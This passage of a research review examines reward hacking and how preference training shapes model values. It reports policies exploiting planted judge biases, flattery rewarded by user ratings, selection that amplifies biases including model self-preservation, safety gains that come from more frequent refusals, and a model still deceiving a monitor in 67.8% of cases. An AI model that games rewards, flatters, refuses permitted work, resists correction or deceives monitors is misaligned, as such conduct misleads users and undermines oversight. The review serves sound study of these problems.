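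OpenAI's checks before release may have had the same weakness as the new reward. They included tests with a small number of users, which measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and how much people used the model. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, a flattering model will tend to pass a test that relies on those ratings. Futurism also reports that the company overrode concerns from expert testers.

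### Planted biases in a rubric judge

In deployed systems, researchers can rarely tell which of a judge's biases a model has learned to exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this visible by adding a known bias to the reward:

reward = score from the rubric + 0.5 × (1 if the answer has the favoured feature, otherwise 0)

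The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions, with a reward that favored one of four features at a time. The features were particular words, a fixed format, phrases of blessing, and praise for the answer itself. One LLM judge scored each answer against a rubric, and another checked for the feature. The two tasks and four features make up the eight planted biases mentioned earlier, and the policy exploited six of them. In those six runs, the total reward kept rising while the rubric score stalled or fell.

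The policy may have found some biases later than others because the favoured features were initially less common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones. On the instruction task, the policy began to exploit the favoured words after 116 steps. At the start of training, the odds that an answer contained these words were about the same for successful and unsuccessful answers (an odds ratio of 1.09). Self-praise took 478 steps, and its odds were about half as high in successful answers (a ratio of 0.53). Training for quality presumably delayed self-praise, although six cases are too few to establish a general rule.

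Training with the bonus for self-praise lowered the model's score on a health benchmark from 42.8 to 36.1, while training on the rubric alone raised it to 47.4. After training on the instruction task, the model given the same bonus followed instructions much less well than the one trained without it (23.7 against 33.3), but scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard, a general test in which an LLM judge compares answers (10.5 against 8.5). Wang and colleagues suggest that the judge may favor the same habits that the bonus rewarded.

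A bonus of 0.5 is large in this experiment because the researchers counted any rubric score above 0.5 as a success. Natural biases are often weaker. The "clean" score also came from a language model, so it has the same weakness as Gao and colleagues' gold model.

### When the bias comes from the policy's own answers

In all these cases, some part of the reward favoured the wrong thing. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, show that training can amplify a bias even when the annotators dislike it. Preference data usually consist of the policy's own answers. If the better answers happen to share an irrelevant habit, annotators who choose on quality will also keep choosing the habit.

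To test this, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to have such a habit. When a prompt contained the words "can you", the model tended to give either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each prompt by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers used the best and the worst as a training pair. Only the best answer mentioned "AI" in 41.2% of the pairs, and only the worst did in 0.1%. People who repeated the ranking produced a similar imbalance (36.1% against 1.3%).

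The reward model trained on these pairs learned to reward the word "AI" itself. It gave a higher score to the version with the word in 76.9% of new pairs whose content was otherwise similar, even though GPT-4.1, which had supplied the labels, preferred the version without it in 79.4% of such pairs.

Training on this reward raised the share of answers that mentioned "AI" from 19% to 100%, and DPO had the same effect. Picking the best of 16 answers with the reward model raised the share from 20% to 60%. GPT-4.1 also rated the answers as better, so a developer who tracked only quality would have considered the training a success.

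Hahm and colleagues repeated the best-of-n test with nine other biases, including claims that one sex is superior, promotion of Coca-Cola, and self-preservation by the model. Selection made all nine more common. The researchers had deliberately trained each bias into the policy, so the results show that selection can amplify such biases, but not how often a policy's good answers share a harmful bias by accident.

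A better reward model doesn't solve this problem. When researchers selected answers with outside reward models that had no preference for the word, it still became more common, because the answers containing it were better. It stopped becoming more common only when the researchers made the answers with and without it equally good. Existing methods for making preference training more robust either failed to remove the bias or made the answers worse. A developer who knew about the habit could write good answers that lack it and add them to the comparisons, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues added counterexamples for jargon and vagueness. To find unknown habits, Hahm and colleagues propose looking for features that appear mostly in a model's best answers, but this search will also find features that make the answers good.

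## Does training change a model's values or only its wording?

A reward can change how a model talks without changing what it does. Rewarding a used-car dealer's chatbot for honesty might teach it to tell buyers that a car has been in a collision, or it might only teach it to praise honesty. Researchers can partly distinguish these outcomes by testing whether the change carries over to new questions, survives attempts to reverse it, and appears in the model's choices as well as its stated opinions.

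### Fine-tuning sets most of a model's stances

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the positions that models took on 11 disputed topics, such as immigration and abortion, during training. The researchers asked saved copies of a model 50 questions on each topic and sampled five answers to each question. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. The researchers averaged these probabilities and called the result the model's value on that topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them. The method can detect a change of opinion, but not whether a model acts on its opinions.

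The researchers fine-tuned pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on example answers from one of two public collections. WildChat contains real conversations with a chatbot, and about 72% of its sampled answers on these topics are neutral. Alpaca is synthetic, and 67% of its sampled answers are supportive. The models picked up these leanings, often very early in training. WildChat raised Llama 3 3B's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and that probability was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. Alpaca hardly changed the probability of a neutral answer but raised that of a supportive one by 0.15. Developers use both collections to teach models to follow instructions, so they may be shaping the models' opinions unintentionally.

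Preference training came next, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), DPO and SimPO. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the policy against a separate reward model with a KL penalty. SimPO is a relative of DPO that needs no frozen copy of the starting model. The comparisons came from UltraFeedback, a popular public collection, and Anthropic's collection on helpfulness and harmlessness.

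Preference training seems to have made the models somewhat more opinionated, even if it rarely reversed an opinion. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that it changed the models' values very little, which seems too strong given some of their own results. With UltraFeedback, support on climate change rose by 0.27 under SimPO and 0.20 under PPO, both more than the 0.15 rise on immigration from training on Alpaca. Neutral answers also became less common, by 0.05 to 0.24, under all three methods on each of the three topics reported in detail.

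The researchers' explanation for the small changes is convincing. In both collections, the chosen and rejected answers usually take similar stances and differ in length, tone or style. Revel and colleagues' analysis of Anthropic's collection supports this. Such pairs teach a reward model almost nothing about immigration, so any leaning it has on the subject probably comes from its base model.

### Preference data built to differ in values

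To test the explanation, Bhatia and colleagues made comparisons in which the two answers did disagree. For 9,453 prompts, Qwen2.5-72B wrote one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. They then made two versions of the data, always marking the supporting answer as preferred in one and the opposing answer as preferred in the other.

Training on preference data that favored support for immigration raised Llama 3 3B's support by 0.53 with DPO and by 0.15 with SimPO. When the data favored opposition, DPO shifted the model toward it, but opposition did not become its main stance. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which DPO shares, predicts this kind of asymmetry because training multiplies the starting odds. If a preference multiplies the odds by 7.4, a stance that starts at 5% rises only to 28%.

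PPO barely moved the model, changing support by 0.00 in one version and −0.02 in the other. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, and found larger shifts when they weakened it. A reward model that couldn't separate the two stances well would have the same effect. Of the three methods, only PPO uses a separate verifier, so this result bears most directly on verifier bias. It suggests that a strong penalty can keep a verifier's bias from affecting the policy. But this depends on the settings, and a biased reward model did change the policy in the alignment-tampering experiment.

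### How training amplifies an uneven mix of opinions

Real training data seldom favour one side in every example, so Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the mix in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They took survey questions from OpinionQA on which the majorities of two groups gave different answers, such as 200 questions that divide Democrats and Republicans. Other pairs of groups differed in education or religion. The researchers then built 11 sets of training data in which the first group's answers made up from 0% to 100% of the examples, in steps of 10 percentage points.

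They measured the result with two scores:

agreement = (answers matching group 1) / (answers matching group 1 + answers matching group 2)

amplification = agreement − p if p is above 0.5, or p − agreement if p is below 0.5

Here p is the first group's share of the training examples. In an invented example, 70% of the training examples give the Democratic majority's answer, so p is 0.70. On 100 test questions, the trained model gives the Democratic answer 81 times, the Republican answer 9 times and some other answer 10 times. Its agreement is 81/(81 + 9) = 0.90, and its amplification is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. The maximum amplification for this mix is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30.

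Some amplification could come from the scoring alone. A model that gave every Democratic answer a probability of 70% would match the training mix exactly, but counting only its most probable answers would give an agreement of 1. The amplification remained when Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities instead.

Three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were trained along five paths. Every path began with fine-tuning on example answers. One stopped there, and the others continued with DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. On reworded versions of training questions, all five paths amplified the imbalance. The two that ended in GRPO amplified it less than the other three, especially the one that used DPO first. A likely reason is that GRPO provides little training signal once nearly all the sampled answers agree.

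On questions that the training data didn't cover, the models still leaned toward the group with more examples, though by less than the training mix did, so they had learned something more general than a list of answers. The lean grew as the group's share rose from 30% to 70% and levelled off outside that range. When the models reasoned before answering, their agreement with the group stayed close to its share of the training mix, so reasoning removed most of the amplification but kept the preference.

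All the opinions in this study come from the training examples, so its results apply to verifier bias only where a reward encodes the same imbalance. A verifier that approved the Democratic answer in 70% of disputed cases would be comparable to the invented example. A verifier that consistently favored one side would be more like a training mix with nearly 100% of examples on that side, which leaves almost no room for amplification.

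### Undoing a preference

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a developer can train a preference away. They began with 11 fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B, whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. A second round of fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mix of data brought every copy to equal agreement with the two parties. DPO on a balanced mix barely moved the copies, and an extreme copy needed data in which the opposing party had a clear majority. For some copies, no mix restored balance when the training path included GRPO. Fine-tuning is therefore the most dependable of these methods for removing a preference, but it is also among those that most amplify an imbalance.

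Two models can give the same answers and still differ in how easily those answers can be changed. Liu and colleagues took models that leaned Democratic after training and tried to make them give Republican answers. They prompted the model to disregard its earlier instructions and pick the Republican answer, scaled down the parameter changes from the last stage of training, or fine-tuned the model further on Republican answers. The table shows how many Democratic answers flipped in models that had gone through three stages of training.

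| Lean after the first stage | Flipped by the prompt | Flipped by scaling down the last stage | Flipped by further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 11% | 6% | 28% |
| Neutral | 54% | 8% | 41% |
| Republican | 6% | 57% | 83% |

The last row is the most informative. Models that had once leaned Republican resisted the prompt very well, so a developer who tested them only with prompts would have thought their new preference was firm. But further fine-tuning reversed most of their answers. The 57% is less surprising, because scaling down the last stage partly removes whatever that stage taught. Models that had moved in the opposite direction showed the same pattern, but more weakly (21% and 62%). Later training seems to have hidden the first preference without fully erasing it.

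### Preferences that pass through maths answers

OpenAI's models spread their habit of mentioning goblins through reused text that contained the words themselves, but Liu and colleagues found that a preference can also spread through text that never mentions its subject. They chose pairs of Llama models with opposite leanings as teachers. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions about commonsense, academic knowledge or school maths, and the researchers then fine-tuned smaller student models on the answers.

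Students of opposite teachers differed in the same direction as their teachers in every combination tested, including Qwen and OLMo students and students trained only on solutions to maths problems. The transfer was weakest for the Qwen student. A preference that students can learn from maths solutions can't consist only of political phrases, so this is good evidence that training changed more than the teachers' wording. Developers also can't make reused text neutral just by deleting the opinions.

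### Changing one value can move others

Training a model on one of Schwartz's values might also shift neighbouring and opposing values. In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) tried to measure this. Their dataset of 29,568 cases pairs everyday scenarios with actions that express or suppress a value. Models rated the actions on a five-point scale before and after an intervention meant to change one value. For each pair of Schwartz's ten values, Chen and Shen calculated how strongly the changes in the two values correlated across cases. They call the overall strength of these correlations the tax, because when it is high, a developer cannot change one value without changing others.

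With prompts that contained worked examples, the tax stayed between 0.09 and 0.15 for all four models, whatever the size of the intended change. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's rating of hedonism moved 0.83 points in the intended direction at a tax of 0.13, while GPT-4o-mini's rating of stimulation moved 0.14 points in the wrong direction at a tax of 0.12. Conformity, tradition and security were often the values most tied to other values.

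The word "tax" overstates the coupling. The paper's formula can produce the reported figures only if it leaves out each value's correlation with itself. A tax of 0.12 then corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.04 between two values. The measure also counts helpful and harmful side effects the same way.

The evidence on training, as opposed to prompting, is thin. Chen and Shen trained only Qwen3-4B, mainly to lower its rating of power. DPO moved ratings by up to 0.125 points in the intended direction, while fine-tuning on examples ranged from 0.029 points in that direction to 0.081 in the wrong one. The paper's text reports a larger gain from fine-tuning, but its figures for individual checkpoints show the opposite. The paper is more useful as a reason to test values other than the rewarded one than as an estimate of how much they will move.

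### OpenAI's training on graded traits

The strongest case for training values with a grader comes from OpenAI. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction, and acting in ways that would still seem fair if the parties traded places. A language model wrote realistic conversations that stress-tested each trait in 12 domains, including health, law and engineering. In a business decision, for example, planning for risks could mean avoiding commitments that the user can't reverse.

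Each conversation came with its own criteria for a good response and a list of failures to avoid, and the reward depended on meeting the criteria and avoiding the failures. The paper doesn't name the model or program that applied them. The researchers replaced 5% of an ordinary reinforcement learning mix with these conversations. They compared the resulting model with a baseline trained on only the ordinary mix, from the same starting point and with the same amount of compute.

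On new conversations of the same kind, the average trait score rose from 0.406 to 0.607. The trained model also beat the baseline on 44 of 53 other tests, which different teams had built to measure deception, cheating on tasks, safety and the quality of health advice, among other things. Its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

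Two further runs tested whether the gains depended on overlap between the training and test domains. A model trained without any health or science conversations still improved on health tests. Another, whose trait conversations were all about health, beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests outside health. This second model avoided cheating on impossible coding tasks in 40.0% of cases, compared with 13.6% for the baseline. In a blog post about the study, Jagadeesh and colleagues say that this transfer surprised them at first. Learned phrasing can't easily explain it, because careful phrases about medication wouldn't stop a model from cheating on code.

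### Could the graders share a bias?

The graders used in training and testing might reward the same surface features. One of the 15 traits is making assumptions and uncertainty visible. If both sets of graders give extra credit for stating doubts and listing precautions, training will teach the model to do both, and its scores will rise on many tests even if its advice is no better.

As a control, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, whereas the trait-trained model improved on seven. So the conversations alone don't explain the gains. A shared preference for polished answers doesn't explain them either, since a helpfulness reward would probably have taught polish too. The control can't rule out a shared preference for visible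 caution, because a helpfulness reward is unlikely to encourage it.

The tests give some protection because they used a variety of graders. HealthBench, for example, uses rubrics written by physicians, so its criteria are independent of the training criteria. But if a language model decides whether an answer meets them, its biases can still affect the score. Sixteen of the 53 tests used prompts from real ChatGPT traffic or other production data. The trained model won 14 of these, but by an average of only 3.6 points. The average for the other 37 works out at about 11.5 points. Perhaps real prompts leave less room for improvement, or the artificial tests are more like the training conversations.

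More frequent refusals might also explain the gains. The trained model refused or partly refused 23.9% of prompts in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% of everyday prompts, compared with 1.5%. On prompts that neither model refused, the trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests, by 0.11 on average.

Seven of the 20 tests in that average measured the trained traits themselves, and they gained about 0.20 each, while the other 13 gained about 0.06. When refused prompts were left out, the gains on some of the most important tests nearly disappeared, with changes of −0.003 for deception in the model's written reasoning, +0.002 for scheming and +0.016 for compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec. Much of the improvement on these tests therefore seems to consist of refusing more often, although refusing can be the right response and leaving out refused prompts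 may remove the hardest cases. On impossible coding tasks, by contrast, the gain among unrefused prompts was 0.22.

Grader bias can't explain the trained model's gains on tests checked against an answer key or by whether code works, which were 4.7 points on graduate-level science questions and 7.1 points on software engineering. It isn't obvious why training on fairness and honesty would improve a model's programming. The baseline run may have turned out badly by chance. The error bars can't rule this out because they show variation between test samples, not between repeated training runs. The runs with only health data and with no health data also beat the baseline, but a weak baseline would make all three runs look better than they are.

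A shared grader bias could therefore explain part of the gain, though the paper doesn't show how much. It is unlikely to explain all of it, given the transfer from health to coding. The most direct check would be for people to grade both models' answers without knowing which model wrote them.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to push the models into bad behaviour. A prompt to give poor medical guidance lowered the baseline's average score on five health tests from 0.395 to 0.144, but the trained model's only from 0.455 to 0.336. Both models responded about equally to a prompt for careful guidance, so the trained model hadn't just become less responsive to instructions. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the trained model's score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a comparison model that had received no reinforcement learning. The greater resistance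 may therefore come from reinforcement learning in general and not from the traits. The flipped opinions in the study by Liu and colleagues are another reason not to treat resistance to prompts as proof that a value is firmly settled.

### Do models act on the values they state?

*From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (Nie, Mai and colleagues, 2025) changed only how models rated statements about a value, then looked for changes elsewhere. The researchers wrote 594 statements expressing Schwartz's ten values and had three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters rate, from 1 to 6, how much each statement motivated them. To lower one value, they fine-tuned a model to rate that value's statements 1 and to keep its usual ratings for the other nine values. They trained a control model the same way, but on its usual ratings for all ten values.

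On new statements, ratings of the target value fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points on average, while ratings of the other values moved by 0.2 to 0.6. A developer relying on a questionnaire would have concluded that the training worked.

The researchers then used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, someone who has only recently got out of debt refuses to lend a friend a large sum. A model that cares less about security should be more inclined to blame the writer. GPT-4o labelled the value at stake in each post and the verdicts to expect from models that rate it high or low, and two people judged a sample of the labels to be mostly reasonable. The score for each post was:

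gain = change in P(expected verdict) − change in P(opposite verdict) + ½ × change in P(third verdict)

Suppose the control model gives "not in the wrong" 60%, "in the wrong" 30% and "neutral" 10%, and the trained model gives them 50%, 36% and 14%. The gain is the sum of the three changes, 10 + 6 + 4, or 20%. Nie and colleagues measured a similar average for Qwen3 8B (18.5%) and lower ones for Llama 3.1 8B (10.6%) and Falcon3 7B (5.1%). A complete switch from one verdict to its opposite would score 200%, so a drastic change in stated values produced a modest change in judgements.

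All three models lowered their ratings of conformity, but their judgements moved slightly in the wrong direction. This seems partly due to the phrasing of the training statements. Those about conformity mostly described following rules and showing restraint, while statements about most other values described things a person does. Rewriting the conformity statements to describe actions made the gain positive in all three models, though it stayed below 4%. Rewriting the statements for three other values to emphasise constraint reduced the gain each time. For universalism in Qwen3 8B, it fell from 14.6% to −11.8%. Whether training on a value changes a model's judgements can therefore depend on how the training data phrases that value.

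To test something closer to action than verdicts on Reddit posts, Nie and colleagues used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text games in which a model chooses what to do next and can earn points by harmful means. Models trained to care less about achievement scored fewer points in all three cases and committed fewer violations. Training models to value power less had no consistent effect. Llama's play showed more power-seeking than before, and Qwen scored more points. The researchers suggest this is because the survey statements describe power as legitimate influence and recognition, while the games measure what a player does to gain power over others.

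These models learned from ratings, not from a verifier's reward. OpenAI's trait-trained model, which learned from graded answers, did better than its baseline on MACHIAVELLI and on a test of harmful tasks for AI agents. It also deceived less often when using tools, even though the training hadn't targeted tool use. But while the model had become measurably more truthful in conversation, it still acted deceptively 67.8% of the time, down from 91.3%, in a test of whether a monitor could catch such deception.
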